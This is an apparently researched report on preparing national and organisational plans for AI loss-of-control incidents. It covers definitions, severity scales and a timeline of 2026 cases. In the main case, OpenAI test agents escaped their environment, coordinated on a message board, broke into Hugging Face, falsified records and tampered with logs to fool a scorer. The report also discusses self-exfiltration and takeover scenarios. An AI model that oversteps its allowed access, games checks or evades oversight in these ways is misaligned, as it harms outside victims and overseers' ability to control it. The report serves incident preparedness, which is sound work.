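# Preparing for loss of control of AI: what a national or organisational readiness plan needs to cover

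## What loss of control means and what a readiness plan is for

Loss of control of AI means that an AI system acts outside the effective control of the people responsible for it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the concern in the early decades of computing. It has become a practical matter with AI agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how, in July 2026, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that stores AI models and datasets. A readiness plan consists of the written arrangements, people, powers and tools that a company or government prepares in advance to detect, contain and recover from such an incident.

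Some governments had raised the subject before that summer. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, as saying in October 2025 that his service had to think about autonomous systems that may evade human oversight. A plan needs to define the event that triggers it, but the published definitions differ.

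### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. (General-purpose systems can perform a wide variety of tasks; the language models behind today's agents are the main example.) The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the wording "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case counted if people could regain control at extreme cost. The new definition includes such cases, and they are the ones where a response plan can make a difference. The 2026 report also concentrates on active loss of control, where a system undermines oversight by its own actions. In passive loss of control, people stop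 exercising oversight, for instance because the system's decisions come too fast to check or because staff trust them too much.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a study that the British government commissioned from RAND, a US-based research organisation. It defines loss of control as a failure of oversight in which people no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The word "potentially" is useful to planners because it allows a response to begin before anyone knows how bad the damage will be.

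A graded scheme comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models can deceive the people who test them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly; persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. From the result they derived three grades:

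- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and of maximum severity, as in human extinction. The other four fall here.

Only the bounded and strict grades count as loss of control in this scheme. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues started from the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US assessment of national risks counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation.

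The grades are useful vocabulary, but the boundary is less exact than the $1.4 billion figure suggests. The same 2011 assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and the cheapest scenario that Stix and colleagues plotted would cost about $30 billion, so the literature they read does not establish a boundary at or near $1.4 billion. A more serious problem for planners is that Stix and colleagues used one cost estimate for both axes, so an incident cannot score low on damage and high on persistence. An agent that has copied itself to rented servers around the world, and has so far done nothing else, has caused almost no damage but may be very hard to remove. A duty officer would want to treat it as an emergency at once, but a scale based on economic cost would class it as an inconvenience. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries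 are inexact and that cost may not be a perfect proxy.

### How the choice of definition changes the plan

Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This is not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was simple. In Apollo's scheme it is a deviation. Oversight failed, so the case would meet RAND's definition if losing the database was potentially catastrophic, but few companies' databases are that important. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is broader and covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, it includes the wiped database. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a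 significant impact on the EU market.

A plan for the wiped database is simple and involves only one company. It needs someone on call who is authorised to revoke the agent's credentials, a recent backup, and a log that engineers can use to reconstruct what happened.

At the other end, in one scenario from Apollo's review, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, people pull systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. All three definitions cover this case. The plan for it must include a legal power to disconnect other people's equipment, a way to run hospitals by hand in the meantime, and a test to confirm that the AI is gone before anyone reconnects. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained system working against its operators might leave dormant copies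 on scattered devices, which would restart the incident if containment were lifted early. For scenarios in which regaining control is impossible, Gruetzemacher proposes investing beforehand in infrastructure that such a system could not seize, but offers no response plan.

A serious plan needs to cover small cases too. In the first hour, responders won't know what it will take to regain control, which they learn by trying, or the economic damage, which they can only add up afterwards. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse, and that control can be lost without any clear moment of loss. It is therefore sensible to set a low threshold for starting the plan and a high one for its drastic measures. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, similarly recommends different legal obligations and operational responses for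 each grade.

The trigger also should not depend on proof that an AI system has seized power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If a malfunctioning agent disables a control room, for example, neither the operators nor the agent is in control.

Experts also disagree about whether the events of 2026 count as loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events". The United Nations' scientific panel on AI more cautiously described the Hugging Face episode as a real-world warning of a path to losing control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

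### Preparedness is a separate task from prevention

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into a cycle. Prevention aims to stop an incident from starting. For an AI agent, that means training it to follow instructions and giving it no more access than its task requires. Preparedness is work done in advance on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail, such as deciding who may shut the agent down and checking that the shutdown works. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and verifying it. Response starts with containment, which stops the incident from spreading or continuing, followed by neutralisation, which removes the threat so that containment can end. Recovery restores services, and people use what they have learned to improve prevention and preparedness. Gruetzemacher follows nearly the same sequence and matches it to the US National Institute of Standards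 and Technology (NIST) guide to computer security incidents.

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is a form of prevention. Gruetzemacher observes that research has dealt almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and very little with what to do once a system is operating outside human control. Stix and colleagues argue that even perfect alignment would not remove the need to plan for loss of control, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur. They add that to rule these out, a developer would have to show in advance that no unknown failure remained, a standard no complex technology has met.

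The two tasks also call for different people and different powers. An alignment researcher studies a model over months. An incident responder has to stop a system whose behaviour may still be unexplained, using whatever authority already exists. Some preparation also has to happen before an incident because it affects whether leaders will act. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown of infrastructure if they know the resulting harm will be manageable. Food and power reserves can limit that harm, but they have to be built up in advance.

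Experts disagree about how much preparation is worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) takes counter-terrorism and pandemic planning as models, since experts in those fields also prepare without knowing the exact nature or timing of the threat. The sceptics' objection is strongest against expensive measures that would help only in a catastrophe. It is much weaker against a tested off switch or an up-to-date contact list, which are cheap and would have helped in the case of the wiped database. However, Somani and colleagues caution that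 containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, so a readiness plan cannot replace prevention.

Several large developers publish documents with "preparedness" or "safety framework" in the title, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These documents mainly tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of ability, the developer promises stronger protections before going further. A readiness plan differs because it starts from an event, which may involve a model that passed every test. The frameworks also bind only the developers that write them, so they are of little help to a hospital or a bank that runs someone else's model.

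Some developers also prepare for events. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were planning privately for the aftermath of a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Outsiders cannot judge these plans while they remain private.

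### What RAND found missing in 2025, and what has changed

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control or responding to it. Experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to it and which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating incidents to people with wider powers. Above all, there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They first recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

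There are now more definitions, some of them official. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report. In September 2026 the UN panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. On 16 October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published the most practical text, a set of ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the practices' central term, the "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). This occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

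An operator can apply this definition within the first hour because it sets no minimum for economic damage and no condition about the cost of regaining control. If an outsider hijacks an agent by planting instructions in the text it reads, however, the agencies regard the agent's actions as instructed and don't treat the hijack as primarily a control incident. That may be right for later analysis, but a plan should cover both kinds of incident, because the operator may not know the cause at the start and the steps to stop the agent are much the same.

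The practices are voluntary, and Gruetzemacher says there is still no general agreement on how to define loss of control. Progress on warning signs is also partial. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) is a report on indications and warning, but in December Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

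The emergency threshold has changed least. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decided how, when and what to report. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international compact that would include incident reporting, with agreement due at a summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. For now, plan writers have to choose the threshold without an agreed international standard.

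### Who needs a plan, and what belongs in it

The developer trains a model and holds its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so it can halt a training run or withdraw the model from every customer. The developer's plan has to cover testing as well as products, because the agents that reached outside systems in 2026 did so before release. A deployer runs a model in its own operations, whether or not it also built the model. The deployer can cut off an agent's credentials, tools and network access without waiting for the developer, provided someone has recorded what those are.

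Operators of critical infrastructure need a plan even if they don't use AI, because another organisation's agent may attack them, as one did to Hugging Face. Governments need a plan for incidents that affect several organisations or that the developer lacks the power to handle. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because anyone can download them and no company can recall the copies.

The parts of a plan are much the same for all of them, although a company will mostly need to know whom to call for the two that concern government:

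- the scenarios it covers, with severity levels that fix in advance who hears of an incident and what they do
- target times for detection, containment and notification
- indicators to monitor, and the threshold at which each agreed action falls due
- a route for reporting an incident inside the organisation and to outside authorities
- measures for containment, neutralisation and recovery, and the names of those who may order them
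- government measures for a system that its developer cannot contain
- a lead department, its legal powers and its contacts in other countries
- a schedule of exercises, and a duty to revise the plan after each exercise or real incident

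## How long detection, containment and notification took in the incidents of 2026

A plan should base its target times on how long detection, containment and notification take in practice. The attack on Hugging Face offers the best evidence, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published dated accounts and outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own. In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later.

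### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could reach a shared server that supplied software packages.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists several occasions when its staff noticed something wrong. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message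 board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Agents gained administrator access to the server on 4 July. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought the server down. OpenAI took the server offline that day, told the vendor about the weakness on 6 July, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

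The first alert came about a day after the agents gained administrator access, and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The slow step was deciding that the alert mattered. OpenAI began to shut ExploitGym down on 19 July, 22 days after the alert. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July how significant the message board was.

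OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the company is the only source for this claim. An alert also helps only if responders stop the test. On 27 June, they saw the evidence and let the test continue.

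### The attack and Hugging Face's response

The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used a new message board from 8 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and early the next morning agents obtained the first confidential data from a production machine. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on the machine. According to OpenAI, the agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters within 13 hours.

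Some accounts put the start two days earlier. noze's company blog post *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July, counts roughly 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. The actions on 9 July were preparations, such as the escape from the test environment. Hugging Face could hardly be expected to notice those, so 11 July is the fairer starting point for judging its response.

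When Hugging Face noticed the attack is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That points to detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which would more naturally mean Monday. The company's monitoring used a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a weekend signal had waited for attention.

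Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, roughly two days after the first leak of production data. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They needed less than a day to spread, so a two-day response could limit the damage but not prevent it. The damage to customers was small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a finding that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cyber tests.

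The two-day figure also makes the defence look more effective than it was. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know which. Hugging Face was therefore shutting out a much weaker attack on 13 July than on 11 July, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to contain all 700 agents.

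Hugging Face could have avoided one delay in its investigation. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would normally expect. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one.

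### From disclosure to attribution

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July it had reported the attack to the police, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

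An alert about something else led OpenAI to the answer. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents were again extending their access. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a server outside their test environment.

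OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but this was nine days after the break-in and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. Chance played a large part, because OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate if the agents had left its own systems alone on 19 July. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI, but it had not done so by the time it published.

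Other victims waited longer to be notified. On 28 July, 17 days after the break-in, OpenAI (2026) updated its public statement to report that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, plus a few more in other tests, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. OpenAI also took some time to find every copy of the models concerned. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads from the main model's family were shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one further version it had since found.

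### How the public account changed

OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company first disclosed the message board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. The two full reports followed on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in.

Some early explanations were later contradicted or revised. In July OpenAI said that its models were trying to get the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted and, on 30 July, its account of who had run an outside system that the agents used. A first notification has to go out before such points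 are settled, so the sender should expect to correct it.

The evidence on OpenAI's response is weaker than the evidence on the agents, because the outside investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and responded to the attack. The dates for the missed warnings and the shutdown therefore come from OpenAI alone. The evidence on the agents also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published, although they say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’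 behavior, reasoning*, argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

### The Medicare portal and the gaps compared

The timeline of the Medicare case is less clear. OpenAI's agents accessed the portal on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to detect the access, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. More than half of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew, and a stricter duty to notify would not have shortened that part. Even so, at least ten days passed between OpenAI becoming aware and the government finding out, whereas OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of its alert.

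The table compares these cases with the earlier compromise of OpenAI's package server. The Hugging Face attack has two columns because the victim and the developer discovered it separately.

| | OpenAI's package server | Hugging Face: the victim's response | Hugging Face: OpenAI's response | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26 June | 11 July | 11 July | 18 June |
| Detection | Alert on 27 June; administrator access found on 5 July | Between 11 and 13 July | Alert on 19 July; link found on 20 July | August, exact day not established |
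| Who detected it | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | Not established |
| Containment | 5 July, but agents were back online on 8 July | 13 July | 19 to 29 July | Not established |
| Notification of victim | OpenAI was the victim; it told the vendor on 6 July | Hugging Face was the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Publication | August | 16 July | 21 July | Not established |
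| Start to containment | 9 days | About 2 days | 8 to 18 days | Not established |
| Start to notification | Does not apply | Does not apply | 9 days | 84 days |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had stopped the attack before the developer knew its agents were involved. An organisation relying on the developer for a warning would have received none during the attack.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

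Most of the known incidents of 2026 arose in tests, including three breaches by Anthropic's models and cases at Google and Meta. Some commentators therefore blame the way companies set up their tests. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, by Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting attacks, treats the breach more as a failure of process than as a story about capability. OpenAI ran an offensive test with safeguards off, in an environment that the model could escape. Schneier, a security expert, compares the incident to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author released it as an experiment. He asks why OpenAI should not face charges under US computer crime law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face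 systems, companies say*.

The design of the test supports this reading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's trials, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the shared server let them find one another. OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, although OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary.

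But a badly built test does not explain why the agents used the opening as they did. Their instructions allowed only one specified weakness in the target software to be used. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of the agents took part in it. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale falsified records, which agents made while testing ways to deceive a check that OpenAI was not in fact running.

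OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. The main model had learned to be persistent and to collaborate, and it had sometimes been rewarded for getting round obstacles by forbidden means. Attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during one training run. The company describes the result as misaligned behaviour in a rare combination of circumstances. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, because the test gave the agents a motive and a way to get out, and training had made them likely to do so.

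For a readiness plan the distinction matters less, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its cause.

Vectra AI also argues that detection worked, since both companies caught the activity independently. This is broadly right for Hugging Face, although the agents reached sensitive systems before the company detected them. It overstates how well detection worked at OpenAI, where the decisive alert came six days after the attack had ended and concerned different activity.

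### How far the timings carry over

None of this meets the strictest definitions of loss of control. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and OpenAI could switch off the models because they ran on its own computers. The attack would probably count only as a deviation on Apollo Research's scale, because the published damage doesn't suggest a cost near the threshold for bounded loss of control. The timings therefore come from incidents that people could still end by ordinary means, such as revoking credentials and stopping a test.

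The detection times in these incidents may be optimistic as a guide to future ones. The agents aimed to deceive an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to evade human reviewers. They wrote their plans on a message board that any responder with access to the server could read. Agents that hid from their operators would probably take longer to find. The known cases also exclude any that nobody noticed, so they probably understate how long detection usually takes.

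## Choosing the scenarios to plan for and setting severity levels

Planners cannot write separate instructions for every way people might lose control of an AI system, so they choose a few reference scenarios, which are invented but detailed incidents, and check whether their people, powers and tools could deal with each one. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the US government in five steps. They named a threat, described a plausible but not certain scenario, worked out how the government could detect it, worked out how it could prevent or respond to it, and listed the gaps. They warned that real events never match a scenario exactly.

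Planners can choose scenarios by how plausible they are, how serious the consequences would be, and how fast they would unfold. Speed matters because it determines whether a person has time to decide or an automatic mechanism has to act. To keep the list short, planners can add a scenario only if it needs a different response from those already on it. An agent that attacks a bank and one that attacks a hospital require much the same response from the developer, so one scenario can cover both. A model running on computers the developer doesn't control needs its own scenario, because the developer can't switch it off.

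### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

Gruetzemacher sorts scenarios by the response they call for, first separating those in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Only the extremely costly scenarios get a response plan, and Gruetzemacher divides these by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Accidental loss of control has structural causes, such as agents interacting too fast for people to oversee them, or people depending on AI systems so heavily that they cannot agree to switch them off.

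The cause matters because an adversary adapts to the response, whereas an accident stops once someone breaks the links between the systems involved. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic interruptions that operators can quickly reset. Against an adversary, officials should escalate in deliberate steps and hold each step until they verify that the threat is gone.

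Three severity classes then match the measures to the incident:

| Class | Disruption that the incident justifies | Measures against an adversary | Measures for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to closing one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points at which a person must approve |
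| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or closing networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Closing down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

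Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class when the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the stronger measures would cause. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so they make sense only if humanity is about to lose control altogether. The principle is sound, but officials should count the damage they expect as well as the damage so far, because an escaped model is easiest to remove early.

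The taxonomy is more useful for preparing tools than for grading a live incident, because its classes describe what responders should do rather than what they can see. Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that the paper does not explain how to tell an accident from an adversary during detection. Class 0 also includes incidents that a developer can trivially stop, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires regaining control to be extremely costly. The scheme has Class 2 measures for accidents, but Gruetzemacher warns that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at that level because a false alarm would do so much harm.

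### Two other ways to sort scenarios

Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by the severity and persistence of their outcomes, regardless of cause. Persistence covers how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. A plan needs to address both, because switching off an AI system that has released a pathogen, for example, does not stop the epidemic.

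Four of the twelve scenarios that Stix and colleagues costed end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain, whereas Gruetzemacher counts it as a form of accidental loss of control.

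Wasil and colleagues chose their three scenarios as threats to US national security. In one, a company uses an AI system to automate AI research. Progress becomes too fast for the staff to check, and within days or months the system is far more capable than they are. In another, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights and may lose control of it by running it without safeguards. In the third, which involves misuse rather than loss of control, users bypass the safeguards of an open-weight model to develop a biological weapon.

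This approach produces more specific instructions than a taxonomy does. For the runaway research system, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and bring AI and security experts together within 48 hours. For stolen weights, they recommend putting most of the effort into prevention, because nobody can "unrelease" them.

### Four reference scenarios

**Agents in an internal test break into outside systems.** This is the most plausible scenario, because it happened several times in 2026. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent a repeat. The incident unfolds over hours or days, and a conventional emergency plan can handle it because the model still runs on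 the developer's computers. The developer can stop the test while the victim revokes the stolen credentials. But responders should not rely on records that the agents can alter. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, partly by tampering with logs.

**A copy of a model runs beyond its developer's reach.** The model may have copied itself, or someone may have stolen it. Gruetzemacher describes an early "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has become independent but still relies on a few identifiable computers. A conventional plan can work during this window if the company renting out those computers can be reached and is willing to cut off a customer. Later, the copies may spread across cloud services and consumer devices, and removing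 them would take powers that no single company has. An open-weight model has no such window. The evidence for self-copying is weaker than for escapes from tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list copying weights to external servers among the behaviours documented in research, but a model would also have to keep the copy running and hidden. The possible consequences are still serious enough to justify planning for this scenario.

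**Interacting agents fail faster than people can intervene.** Gruetzemacher calls this a cascade event and compares it to a flash crash, in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes. Agents might compete for electricity or cash until they exhaust the supply, although none was trying to cause harm. Each company might see only its own agent behaving normally. A conventional plan fails at the start of such an incident because the damage may be done before the on-call manager joins the call. The plan becomes useful if engineers have already installed circuit breakers, which give people time to find the cause and decide when to restart.

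**People come to depend on AI systems gradually.** Over years, staff lose the skills to work without the systems and oversight weakens, which Gruetzemacher calls slow capture. A conventional emergency plan cannot handle this because nobody would have a clear moment to activate it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) met a similar difficulty when they tested eight escalation criteria on ten AI incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Some harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a very large user base, continue without a clear beginning or end. The criteria for spread are then always met, so responders must either escalate permanently or ignore the problem.

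Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from finance, where firms set a tolerance in advance and act when they exceed it. A hospital could apply this to its dependence on AI by measuring each year how long a ward can run safely with its AI systems off. If the time fell below a preset minimum, the board would have to pay for training or staff. The emergency plan depends on this routine management, because a hospital can only switch off a system it can work without.

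### A severity scale for the first hour

Responders need a severity level before they know which scenario they are in. Existing scales for AI incidents mostly measure harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the AI Incident Database describes a similar scale with ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. These scales suit researchers who classify incidents afterwards, but they would underrate an escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone, as would Apollo Research's cost-based grades.

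Gomez and colleagues avoid this problem by escalating some events immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm. Their list includes the extraction of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox.

The scale below applies the same idea to four things that responders can observe. It is an illustration, and no authority has adopted it.

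| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | One test system or non-essential system | A production system, or several internal systems | Systems that control access, logging or shutdown | Systems that run critical infrastructure |
| Spread outside the organisation | None | Unauthorised contact with outside systems | Access to another organisation's systems | A copy of the model outside the developer's control, or spread that continues after victims try to block it |
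| Ability to stop the system | The first attempt worked | Nobody has confirmed a stop | The system resumed after a stop, or stopping it requires outside help | Nobody knows how to stop every copy |
| Harm | None or trivial | Data lost or service interrupted for up to 24 hours | A longer interruption, or exposure of outsiders' confidential data | Danger to life, or loss of an essential public service |

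The highest entry sets the level, except that Level 4 requires two entries in its column because it leads to the most disruptive measures. An unknown entry counts as Level 2, so responders get help without shutting down a network when they are uncertain. A single escaped copy that a cloud provider can still switch off is therefore Level 3. The incident becomes Level 4 when nobody knows where all the copies are.

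The severity level also determines who acts. At Level 1 the on-call engineer stops the agent and records what happened. At Level 2 an incident lead takes over, with authority to suspend the whole test or service. At Level 3 the chief executive, the affected organisations and the authorities join the response. At Level 4 the government's lead department takes charge. Responders lower the level only after checking that the system has stayed stopped.

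The 24-hour limit comes from the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, which Gomez and colleagues recommend as a model of measurable thresholds. The rules also set thresholds such as 10 per cent of users, 100,000 clients or €100,000 of losses. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, are just as precise but exclude many serious incidents. An organisation would have to adjust the numbers to its own size and services.

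### Three cases on the scale

When the coding agent wiped a company's production database, the incident was Level 2 in its first hour because the agent damaged one production system, did not spread and was easy to stop. The incident would rise to Level 3 if the service were still down a day later.

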